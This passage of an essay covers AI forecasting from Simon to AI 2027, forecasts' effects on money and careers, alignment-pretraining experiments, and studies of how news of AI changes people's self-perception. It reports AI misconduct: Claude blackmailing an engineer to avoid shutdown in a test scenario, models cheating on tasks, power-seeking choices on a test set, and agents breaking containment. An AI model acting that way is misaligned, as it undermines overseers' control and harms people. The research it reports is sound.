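| Simon, 1965 | Machines able "within twenty years" to do "any work a man can do" | Wrong in 1985 |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not", "within the twentieth century" | No such machine by 2000 |
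| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | "Within a generation", few parts of intellect "outside the machine's realm" | Wrong in the 1990s |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | "Within thirty years", the "means to create superhuman intelligence" | Not by 2023 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level machines by 2029, the singularity in 2045 | Not yet due |

Good gave odds as well as a date, while Simon expressed no doubt, so a missed forecast counts less against Good. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period hasn't ended. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. This is the boldest of the forecasts, but it may be a misquotation, since Minsky later disputed it.

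A list like this is a biased sample, because people remember the most embarrassing forecasts. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala were more systematic in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), collecting 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third predicted it would arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. If forecasters in every decade say "about twenty years", we can learn very little about machines from their dates. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the early record for Open Philanthropy in 2016, thought that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers commonly exaggerate it.

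Sceptics also made forecasts, though seldom with dates. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and Aaronson complains that people who named those warning signs have since replaced them with new ones.

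### Asking the researchers

Individual forecasters are self-selected, so AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It received 352 responses in 2016 and 2,778 in 2023. The main question was when machines without human help could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey and by 2060 in the 2022 survey. In the 2023 survey, after ChatGPT appeared, the date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

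The wording of the question moved the forecast date much further. When the 2023 survey asked about fully automating every occupation instead of every task, researchers gave even odds of it happening by 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Researchers' answers also implied earlier dates when they were given a probability and asked for the year than when they were given a year and asked for the probability.

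Wording also affected answers to questions about danger. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents, whose question specified that this would happen because people could not control the AI, gave a median of 10%, even though the second outcome is a special case of the first and can't be more likely. Any single figure from these surveys therefore depends on the question's wording, which can change the answers more than developments in AI between surveys do. The surveys still show that many researchers took such outcomes seriously before the advances of 2026.

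### What failure did

In the usual account, missed promises brought on "AI winters", when funders lost patience. Good evidence supports part of this account. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered the impact its researchers had promised, and British support shrank to a few universities. Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, report that major funders cut investment, especially from 1974. For about a decade, many researchers avoided the term "AI" and called their work machine learning or pattern recognition.

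Disappointment wasn't the only reason AI research lost funding. In 1969 the US Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which told the Defense Department to fund only research with a direct military purpose. Open-ended work would have lost money even if Simon had never made a forecast. The historian Thomas Haigh went further in *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (2023), arguing that the field's membership, conferences and textbooks grew during the 1970s. People began to speak of an "AI winter" only in 1984, as a warning about the boom then under way. A few large laboratories did suffer in the 1970s, and their members wrote much of the field's early history.

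Ballatore and Natale give another reason to doubt the story of rise and fall. They point out that enthusiasm and scepticism about AI have always existed side by side. In the optimistic 1960s, magazines such as *New Scientist* printed both confident claims and attacks on them. The same idea of rise and fall underlies the "hype cycle" that the consultancy Gartner sells, in which excitement about a technology peaks and then collapses.

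Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore call the thinking machine a "technological myth", meaning a belief that becomes pervasive and has real effects, whether or not it is true. Its core beliefs are that thought is calculation, that the brain is equivalent to a computer, that a thinking machine is feasible soon, that computer scientists are heroes about to build it, and that it will surpass people in everything. They argue that failure keeps the myth alive because each failure reopens the debate over whether a thinking machine is possible, and this debate holds the attention of journalists, scientists and funders. They compare AI with parapsychology, a field with far weaker results, where the sociologist David Hess found that dispute between believers and sceptics was a condition of the field's existence.

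The argument explains well why the idea outlived its missed deadlines, but explains less well why the field attracted money. Interest returned in the 1980s with expert systems that companies could sell, and after 2010 with neural networks that worked. Parapsychology has also had decades of controversy, but no boom. The theory is also hard to refute, since it counts both success and failure as strengthening the myth. In 2023 Ballatore and Natale still called human-level AI "technically remote". Since then the public dispute has moved from whether such a machine is possible to when it will arrive, a question whose answers, unlike those to the first, can be checked against a date.

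### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a blog post describing the next five years of AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of what followed. OpenAI hired him for its policy team a year later. He left in 2024, founded the AI Futures Project, and in April 2025 published *AI 2027* with several colleagues. In this scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading laboratory and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027.

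The group has publicly graded its own predictions. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By then, the group's own best guess had moved later than the scenario and begun to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

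The group's evidence changed along with its forecast dates. It had relied on METR's time horizon, but nobody could say what horizon an automated coder would need. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two measures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: company revenue and *uplift*, or how much faster AI makes a company's programmers. They assume that the part of the uplift above 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, so a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast goes to 2 times, then 3, then 5. Adding these measures hardly changed their dates.

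METR's report did. It had estimated that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times (80% of a doubling is 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74, if the shares multiply rather than add). That put reality five months *ahead* of *AI 2027*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers, to arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They reached the first date in several ways:

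| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the group's model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

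The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these methods start from data about one company over roughly one year. The last method is the oddest, because its February date comes from the model's rarest runs. Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a slower pace in May, the date moved later. They disclose these problems and say they could not establish why the model had been wrong. They published in a hurry and said the modelling might contain errors, but that these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

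In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the revision went in the right direction but too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asked why anyone had needed three people from METR to convince them of what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months.

### Two people, the same evidence

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected it by 2030. His evidence included METR's finding and the companies' records. In one summer, the heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers had gone from using about $1,000 of AI a day to over $7,000. At Anthropic, Claude was leading 26% of research work in August, up from under 1% in February.

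Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that models prove things well but show little sign of asking powerful questions. Patel accepted this but argued that the weakness matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want proofs partly because they help them understand concepts. AI companies want a training recipe that works and don't much care why it does, so a machine that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas would be more useful to them than to a mathematics department.

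Some readers objected to Patel's forecast. One commenter, who used AI every day at work, had seen nothing like what he described and asked whether he had a real job that involved using it daily. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) granted that models still learn poorly on the job and that this limits them in most office work, as he had argued for a year and a half. His new forecast begins with AI research, where he thinks this weakness matters less.

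Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, looked at the same year and reached a later date, with a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a 10–20% chance of an explosion driven by software alone within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. If a company has a fixed stock of computers and data, an explosion would require better AI to keep finding much better ways to use that stock, through many rounds, before the gains ran out. This is Good's missing premise about returns, and Erdil thinks the evidence for it is insufficient. He still expects AI to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027 and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

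The two men agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that society needs a plan in either case. The outcome may not show which of them is the better forecaster. If there has been no intelligence explosion by the start of 2029, Erdil will have given that result a probability of about 80% and Kokotajlo a little under 50%, so it would favour Erdil by a factor of only about 1.7. Judging between them would take several more such forecasts.

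### Jobs, money and research that has to finish in time

The effects on careers are easiest to document when people explain their decisions. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo after a forecast, but no public record shows that the forecast was the reason. He testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, according to AI Futures Project. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, announced in 2025 that it would concentrate on AGI because AGI might arrive by 2030. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said both companies were "gambling with our lives". His complaint was about how the companies behave, and the predicted date of superhuman AI may have had little to do with it.

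Forecasts have also reached the advice that scientists give their students. In CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at an MIT research centre, the speaker extended METR's trend and predicted that in early 2027 a model would be able to complete a full day of intellectual work half the time. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026, so the predicted date was roughly a year too late. It is unknown whether any student in the audience changed plans, and nobody seems to have surveyed doctoral students about this, although universities could do so cheaply.

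Forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon make slow research look less worthwhile. Suppose a four-year safety project would be worth 1.5 times as much as a one-year project, but only if it is finished before superintelligence arrives. Erdil puts the chance of having four years at roughly 80%, so the slow project is worth 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much as the quick one. If the chance is 50%, it is worth only 0.75 times as much, and the quick project is the better choice. A slow project worth three times as much would be the better choice at either probability. The dispute over dates should therefore change plans only where slow work is somewhat better than quick work, which is probably true of a great deal of research.

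Some organisations have acted on this reasoning. In January 2024 MIRI, which had done technical work on alignment for over a decade, put policy and public communication first because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. OpenAI's decision to prioritise automating safety research over improving its models at mathematics also makes most sense if time is short. But Mowshowitz also warned against plans that fail if nothing dramatic happens in 2027.

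### Money that follows promises

Forecasts of superhuman AI can help bring it about, because investors who believe it is near buy more computers for the laboratories, and more computers bring it nearer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, argued in a 2024 essay that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, then started an investment fund on that premise. A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion. Investors valued Recursive Superintelligence at $4.65 billion although it had no product, which is hard to explain unless they also expected something similar.

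The evidence that forecasts of superhuman AI drive investment is weaker for the industry as a whole. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that OpenAI and Anthropic would use about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026. But customers of both companies want more computing than the companies can supply, so investors could have funded much of that expansion without seeing any forecast.

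Frightening forecasts may attract money as well. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction advertise the technology's extraordinary power. That could be true of a chief executive addressing investors, but it does not fit Coxon, who gave up the job. Nobody has measured whether such warnings make customers or investors more willing to pay.

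A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" and in the same post urged companies to slow down. If governments or companies listen, 2027 may pass without a superhuman researcher, and critics will add the date to the list of failed predictions that starts with Simon's. The forecasters will have failed to bring about the slowdown they most wanted if nobody listens and the date proves right.

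### When the machines read the forecasts

Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, which is full of stories about machines that turn on people. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, raised the possibility that models learn from these stories how an AI is supposed to behave (*Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, 2025). He called the effect "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

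Readers had made the same charge against *AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that one more story is "a drop in the ocean" and that *post-training*, when developers train a model to be helpful and solve problems, matters more than *pretraining*, when it first learns to predict text. The reply cites a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents saying that Claude constantly cheats on tasks. This made Claude cheat more, but almost any further training aimed at its behaviour sharply reduced the cheating.

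That experiment added the documents after the model's initial training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the training text from the start. They trained four small models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). The first model was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on text filtered to remove material about AI and hostile non-human minds, which made up 9.3% of the main training data. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AI systems chose the harmful action for one model and the good action for the other.

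The test had 4,174 questions, each a short scenario with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI that wanted power or survival. Tice and colleagues used another model to write the questions from texts on AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one question, Agent-4, an AI from *AI 2027*, must choose whether to build a successor loyal to its developers or to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not those in the second.

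| What the model read | Harmful choices, familiar situations | Harmful choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good AI | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good AI had by far the largest effect. Extra stories of harmful AI added six points in familiar situations and nothing in new ones. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so even the worst result looks more like random choice than a consistent tendency to choose harm. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed both neutral and frightening discussion, so the result can't show which did the harm.

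The differences partly survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on extra stories of good AI made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on extra stories of harmful AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train away once a model can recognise it. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far behind the leading ones, that choosing between two answers is a crude test, and that they could train each model only once.

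OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers gave one copy 230,000 of the good documents, another 230,000 of the bad ones and a third neither, then trained all three to reason. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps than in the original experiment. In more realistic conversations, the copies given good and bad documents scored about the same, and both did as well as or better than the third. When the models worked as agents, for example on coding tasks they could pass only by cheating, the researchers found no significant difference. They suggested that reading either kind of document may make a model more alert to the subject. They also said they might have used too few documents or added them too late.

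Anthropic has had better results with a different kind of text. In 2025 it found that Claude, in an invented scenario, would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves, most likely from science fiction. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Training on stories of admirable AI and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such texts lasted through later training.

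This supports the idea that the text a model is trained on sets its default behaviour. But Kutasov and colleagues added stories about AI behaving well without removing those about AI behaving badly, so it remains a guess that science fiction is to blame, as they claim. Their documents also explained why Claude should act well and often mentioned Claude by name, which may be why they improved an agent's behaviour when OpenAI's documents did not.

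On this evidence, writers who warn about dangerous AI do little harm to the models, and the people who train models have good reason to supply stories of machines behaving well. The AI Futures Project had said that if the worry were justified, developers would only need to give an AI a million such stories. A group called Hyperstition has since compiled hundreds of thousands, and Tice and colleagues used some of them in their experiments.

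## Do people see their own minds differently after hearing about advanced AI?

People also read stories about superhuman machines, and they compared themselves with computers long before language models existed. Around 1980 Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, watched children play with computers and with electronic toys that could spell or play noughts and crosses. In *The Second Self* (1984) she described them arguing about whether a toy was alive and whether it could cheat. The psychologist Jean Piaget had found that children judge whether something is alive largely by how it moves, but the children Turkle watched asked what the toy knew and whether it had feelings.

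A twelve-year-old told Turkle that when computers were as smart as people, they would do many of the jobs, but people would still run the restaurants, taste the food, love each other and go to church. He assumed that machines would become as smart as people, and he reserved for people whatever he thought machines would lack. Turkle saw a general pattern in such answers. Since at least Aristotle, people who compared themselves with animals had thought reason made them special, but children who compared themselves with computers chose feeling instead.

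Watching and listening to children can show how they reason, but does little to explain why. These children might have put love above logic even if they had never used a computer. To learn whether hearing about AI changes how people see their own minds, researchers have to tell one group about it and not another, then compare them.

### An article about AI and an article about trees

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, became interested in the question when DeepMind's AlphaGo program was beating the world's best Go players. They told Simmons (*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, 2023) that people discussing these victories often seemed defensive and brought up what the program still couldn't do. According to social identity theory, people define their own group by contrast with others. Santoro and Monin wondered whether AI had become one of those other groups.

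Their paper *The AI Effect* (2023) covers five studies with 5,111 participants. They first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 human traits. People rated humans higher on all 20. The gap was small for ten "shared" traits, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and large for ten "distinctive" ones, such as having a personality, being moral, feeling love and having a sense of humour.

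In the main test, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article on the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than those who read about trees did.

Santoro and Monin then tested other explanations, including whether describing any non-human thing in human terms would have the same effect and whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effect survived these checks. "Every time we mentioned advances in AI, we got this bump," Monin told Simmons. In the last study, a bare mention of such advances was enough to produce the effect.

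"Bump" is a fair word, because samples this large can reveal very small effects. With 400 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation. If the true difference were that size, a random reader of the AI article would rate the distinctive traits higher than a random reader of the tree article about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The experiments are good evidence that news of AI shifts people's answers, but they don't show that it transforms anyone's idea of humanity.

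Santoro and Monin had expected people to protect their sense of being special by playing down the traits they share with AI, but readers of the AI article still considered logic just as essential to being human. They only gave more weight to love, belief and personality. The singularity narrative treats intelligence as what matters most about a mind, yet hearing that machines are becoming more intelligent seems to make people care more about other traits.

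The participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In an article for SPSP, the professional society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin asked whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened by them. They also expected people to seek more human contact and spiritual experience as AI improves, but their experiments measured ratings, not what participants did afterwards.

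### Less essential, or less unique?

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports the result that Santoro and Monin had expected. The researchers ran three experiments with 920 people, whom they recruited through the survey platform Credamo and paid in Chinese yuan. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT and Ernie Bot had reached a remarkable level of *agency*, the capacity to think and act. Another group read that robots were still in their infancy, with a robot vacuum cleaner as an example, and a third group read nothing.

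Everyone then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 among people who had read about capable robots, 5.01 among those who had read nothing and 5.20 among those who had read about primitive ones. A second experiment with 350 people produced the same result for agency but no change in ratings of *experience*, the capacity to feel. People who had read about capable robots were also more likely to agree that the line between humans and machines was blurring.

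The wording of the question may be enough to explain the disagreement with the Stanford experiments, without culture or the arrival of ChatGPT between the two sets of experiments. Santoro and Monin asked how essential logic is to being human, whereas the Credamo participants had to place planning on a scale between robots and humans. Someone who has just read that robots plan well may place planning closer to robots without thinking that it matters any less to people. Even after reading about capable robots, participants on average put these abilities on the human side of the midpoint.

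Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, asked people to rate their own capacities to act and to feel, and how uniquely human those capacities are. After seeing a language model's responses, participants rated their own minds higher on both capacities than before, but considered those capacities less uniquely human.

The two changes are compatible, since a person can admire a machine's answer to a hard question without feeling any less able to think. In *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*, a summary of the paper, the developmental psychologist pilyoung suggested that people protect themselves when the comparison is personal and worry more when it concerns humanity in general. That may be so, but the experiment had only 133 participants and compared the same people before and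 after. Some may have rated themselves higher the second time because the first round of questions had made them think about what their minds can do.

It is the only one of these experiments that asked people directly about their own minds. The others asked about humans in general or about machines.

### When a machine seems to have feelings

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, studied how people see one another. They argued that when a machine seems to have a humanlike mind, people start to see machines and humans as more alike. Because people still rate the machine's mind well below a human one, they come to see the machine as somewhat more human and actual people as somewhat less human. They called this *assimilation-induced dehumanization*.

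In their first experiment, 195 people watched a video of the robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. Everyone then considered three proposals from employers: replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and fitting warehouse staff with wristbands that track every movement. Those who had seen the robot dance were somewhat more willing to support these proposals.

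Later experiments used written descriptions of AI and measured choices with real money at stake. Participants placed an AI and a person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human).

| Experiment | What Kim and McGill measured | Machine seems emotionally capable | Machine seems less so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot video, 195 people | Support for the employers' proposals (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
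| Article on AI, 280 people | Humanness of an average person (0–100) | 77.8 | 83.4 |
| Same article | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
| Customer-service assistant, 331 people | Humanness of a human operator (0–100) | 83.7 | 88.3 |
| Same assistant | Gave a 25-cent bonus to support operators' mental health | 37% | 50% |

The differences in behaviour are larger than one would expect from the small differences in humanness. Kim and McGill measured everything within minutes and said only that people's attitudes changed "at least transiently". But chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same pattern appeared with robots, articles and a virtual assistant, and the team had registered its plans in advance.

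These findings are compatible with Santoro and Monin's. People can decide that love and personality are what make someone human and also see a little less of both in a stranger who answers the phone. If they do both, news of emotionally capable machines is worse for strangers than either result alone would suggest, because strangers seem to have less of the traits that people now consider more important to being human.

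### The robot with X-ray vision

Kim and McGill's second experiment is the most relevant to stories of superintelligence, because its robot had abilities that no human has. They showed 451 people the same two videos and a description of the robot, which for half of them added that it could see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. The scores below measure how much people then denied human qualities to humans in general, on a scale from 1 to 7.

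| | Robot danced | Robot did parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary description | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Description with superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The dancing robot made people seem less human when its description was ordinary, but more human when it was described as having superhuman vision. Kim and McGill explained the reversal with a standard theory of how people use examples. People include an example in their picture of a category if it seems typical, but use it as a standard of comparison if it seems extreme. In earlier research, people judged themselves more athletic after comparing themselves with the racing driver Niki Lauda, but less athletic after comparing themselves with Michael Jordan.

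The robot in the experiment had superhuman eyesight, not a superhuman intellect, so the result doesn't show that stories of superintelligence make people value one another more. As the Michael Jordan example shows, contrast pushes people's judgement away from the example, whether it has more or less of the quality being judged. Contrast with a robot makes people look more human because a robot has less humanity than they do. A superintelligence would by definition be more intelligent than a person, so contrast with it should make people look less intelligent. Someone who has just read about Good's ultraintelligent machine might therefore think people are both warmer and less intelligent than they had supposed.

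If the theory is right, different versions of the singularity story should have different effects. Good and Vinge described machines so far beyond people that the two can hardly be compared, which should produce contrast. Kurzweil expected humans and machines to merge, which encourages people to put both in one category. Nobody has compared the effects of the two stories in an experiment.

A third experiment by Kim and McGill suggests that an AI's intellect alone may do little to make people seem less human. They told each of 651 people about one of three medical programs. A virtual therapist that responded to subtle emotions produced a dehumanization score of 3.12, compared with 2.92 for a brilliant diagnostic program and 2.86 for a simple survey analyser, and the last two scores were too close to tell apart. Most singularity stories are about a vastly more capable version of something like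 the diagnostic program, so the dehumanizing effect is probably more relevant to companion chatbots than to Good's intelligence explosion.

Publicity can make a machine seem to have a mind. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025) had 470 American adults watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Only the companion video made people credit the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. The result held in a second experiment nine months later. The companion video conveys much the same message that made people seem less human in Kim and McGill's work, though Chen and colleagues were not studying views of human minds.

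### Telling people that AI will surpass everyone

The experiment closest to the singularity narrative is a pilot study in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026), which examined whether people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. Many AI safety researchers reject that inference because of the *orthogonality thesis*, associated with Bostrom, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A highly intelligent machine could therefore pursue a terrible goal very effectively.

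Myers and Everett gave 331 people in the United Kingdom one of two accounts of expert predictions about AI. In one, AI was likely to become "far more intelligent than even the most intelligent human", perhaps much sooner than people think. In the other, AI would not match human intelligence in the near or medium term, though it might in a thousand years. Participants then rated the AI of the near future on a scale from 1 to 7.

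| Rating of future AI | After reading that AI will not match humans | After reading that AI will far surpass humans |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 4.21 | 6.13 |
| Morality | 2.57 | 3.20 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.26 | 3.80 |
| Danger | 4.05 | 5.08 |

The forecast of superhuman intelligence made people expect AI to be more moral and trustworthy, but also more dangerous. Expected danger rose the most, by 0.7 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for expected morality. A writer who uses the singularity as a warning can therefore expect to frighten readers but also to reassure them a little.

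Myers and Everett asked people how AI would compare with a human, on a scale from −3 (much less) to 3 (much more). They did not ask people about their own minds, but the answers are indirect evidence of how people saw them. People who had read the superhuman forecast rated AI well above a human in intelligence (1.78) and well below in morality (−1.16), a division similar to the one Turkle's twelve-year-old made. Readers of the sceptical account rated AI's morality even lower, at −1.65, so the superhuman forecast narrowed the moral lead that people gave humans over AI.

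In later experiments, Myers and Everett told participants to treat intelligence as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Participants still expected a more intelligent AI to understand moral rules better, which is reasonable, but also to be more motivated to follow them, which that definition does not imply. They drew similar conclusions about a man called Tom, though when a pill or a technical breakthrough suddenly raised intelligence, the AI's apparent morality improved more than Tom's. Readers evidently come to the narrative with an idea of intelligence that already includes some goodness, much as Cave argued from the concept's history.

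Myers and Everett accept that today's more capable models tend to behave better, but they credit this mostly to deliberate safety training. People who trust a model because it is intelligent may therefore be roughly right for the wrong reason, and they would mistakenly trust a powerful model whose developers had skipped that training.

The pilot study is an imperfect test of the singularity story. It had no group that read a neutral text, so part of the difference may come from the sceptical account lowering people's ratings. Besides their forecasts, the two accounts differed in how they described current chatbots. One described them as answering new questions with complex reasoning, and the other as repeating words without understanding. Neither mentioned machines that improve themselves. To isolate the effect of the singularity story, researchers would have to give two groups the same news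 about what AI can do now and tell only one of them that runaway growth will follow. None of the experiments described here did this, so their effects may come from ordinary news of progress.

### The people who work with it all day

All of these experiments exposed people to AI for a few minutes. Little is known about how regular contact with AI changes what people expect of other humans, according to *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, an Oxford Internet Institute research project on prolonged use. Employees of AI companies have had some of the longest and most intense contact with AI, and a few have described what it is like.

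When Anthropic published figures on how much of its code Claude now writes, it included anonymous remarks from staff. One had not written any code for about five months and called the change a crazy adventure. Another wrote that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters", because the automated work is better and faster than their own will ever be. On days when everything breaks, the same person realises they no longer know what they have been doing. This is a harsher judgement than Jacobs and colleagues' participants passed on themselves, perhaps because Claude was doing this person's job, whereas reading a chatbot's answer to a hard question doesn't threaten anyone's livelihood.

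A third remark was that colleagues used to do each other small favours, such as helping someone get a script to run, and each favour made them a little more aware of one another. Asking Claude is faster and leaves no favour to return, but every request is "a lost bid for human collaboration". Santoro and Monin expected people to seek more human contact as AI improved, while at least one person at Anthropic has noticed less of it. Both could be true if people come to value relationships more while their work gives them fewer reasons to talk.

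A few quotations selected by Anthropic can't show how common such feelings are. The company had good reason to choose vivid ones, since it wanted to persuade readers that something important was happening. But it had little to gain commercially from reporting that its product makes some of its own staff feel useless.

Researchers have also come to define their own skill more narrowly. One employee said that people have the ideas, while the models implement and test them about ten times as fast as before. Another thought the human advantage was seeing the bigger picture. Anthropic calls the remaining human skill "research taste". This may be an example of the habit Monin noticed after AlphaGo, in which people redefine the essential skill as whatever the machine can't yet do. The word "taste" also makes the skill sound more like part of someone's personality than a form of calculation.

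The suspicion is probably unfair, though. Research taste is a form of judgement, so these researchers have not retreated from intellect to love and humour, as participants in the psychology experiments did. Their claim also fits Anthropic's report that Claude is still far behind people at choosing goals. Anthropic added that people hold this advantage only "for now", which someone defending a threatened identity would be unlikely to say.

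The company suggested that AI may acquire taste, as it has other abilities it once lacked, and noted that models had already learned to explain why a joke is funny. A sense of humour was among the ten traits that Santoro and Monin's participants had considered distinctively human. People may still see it that way, because explaining a joke isn't the same as finding it funny. Repeating the original survey of 200 people would show how many of the ten traits people still think only humans have.

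## How do sociologists and historians explain the narrative's hold?

The psychology experiments measured what people thought within minutes of reading about AI, so they can't explain why some people have spent decades building careers, charities and companies around the idea of a singularity, or why the idea has lasted even though many predicted dates have passed. Scholars have four main explanations, which are that the idea may appeal to people as a religion does, continue an older ideology, give companies authority over the future, or spread through a close-knit community that trains its own newcomers. These explanations are compatible, and each fits some believers better than others.

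### A promise of salvation

People who find the singularity ridiculous sometimes call it "the rapture of the geeks" (Grba, 2025, *Insidious Imaginaries*). Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, took the comparison seriously. Early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world describes people who feel alienated from the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies to live in there. Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) found the same three elements in popular science books on robotics and AI, where they carry the authority of science. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) finds that Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and their successors today make a similar promise, that technology will repair a broken world, overcome death and free the mind from the body.

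The religious reading fits Kurzweil's version of the singularity closely. It fits I. J. Good's poorly, because he estimated what his machine would cost, devoted most of his paper to neurons and did not promise anyone a new body. Bostrom's comparison of humans with gorillas includes a possible catastrophe but no salvation. The religious reading is therefore much better at explaining why someone might love Kurzweil's version than why METR measures how fast Anthropic's models improve.

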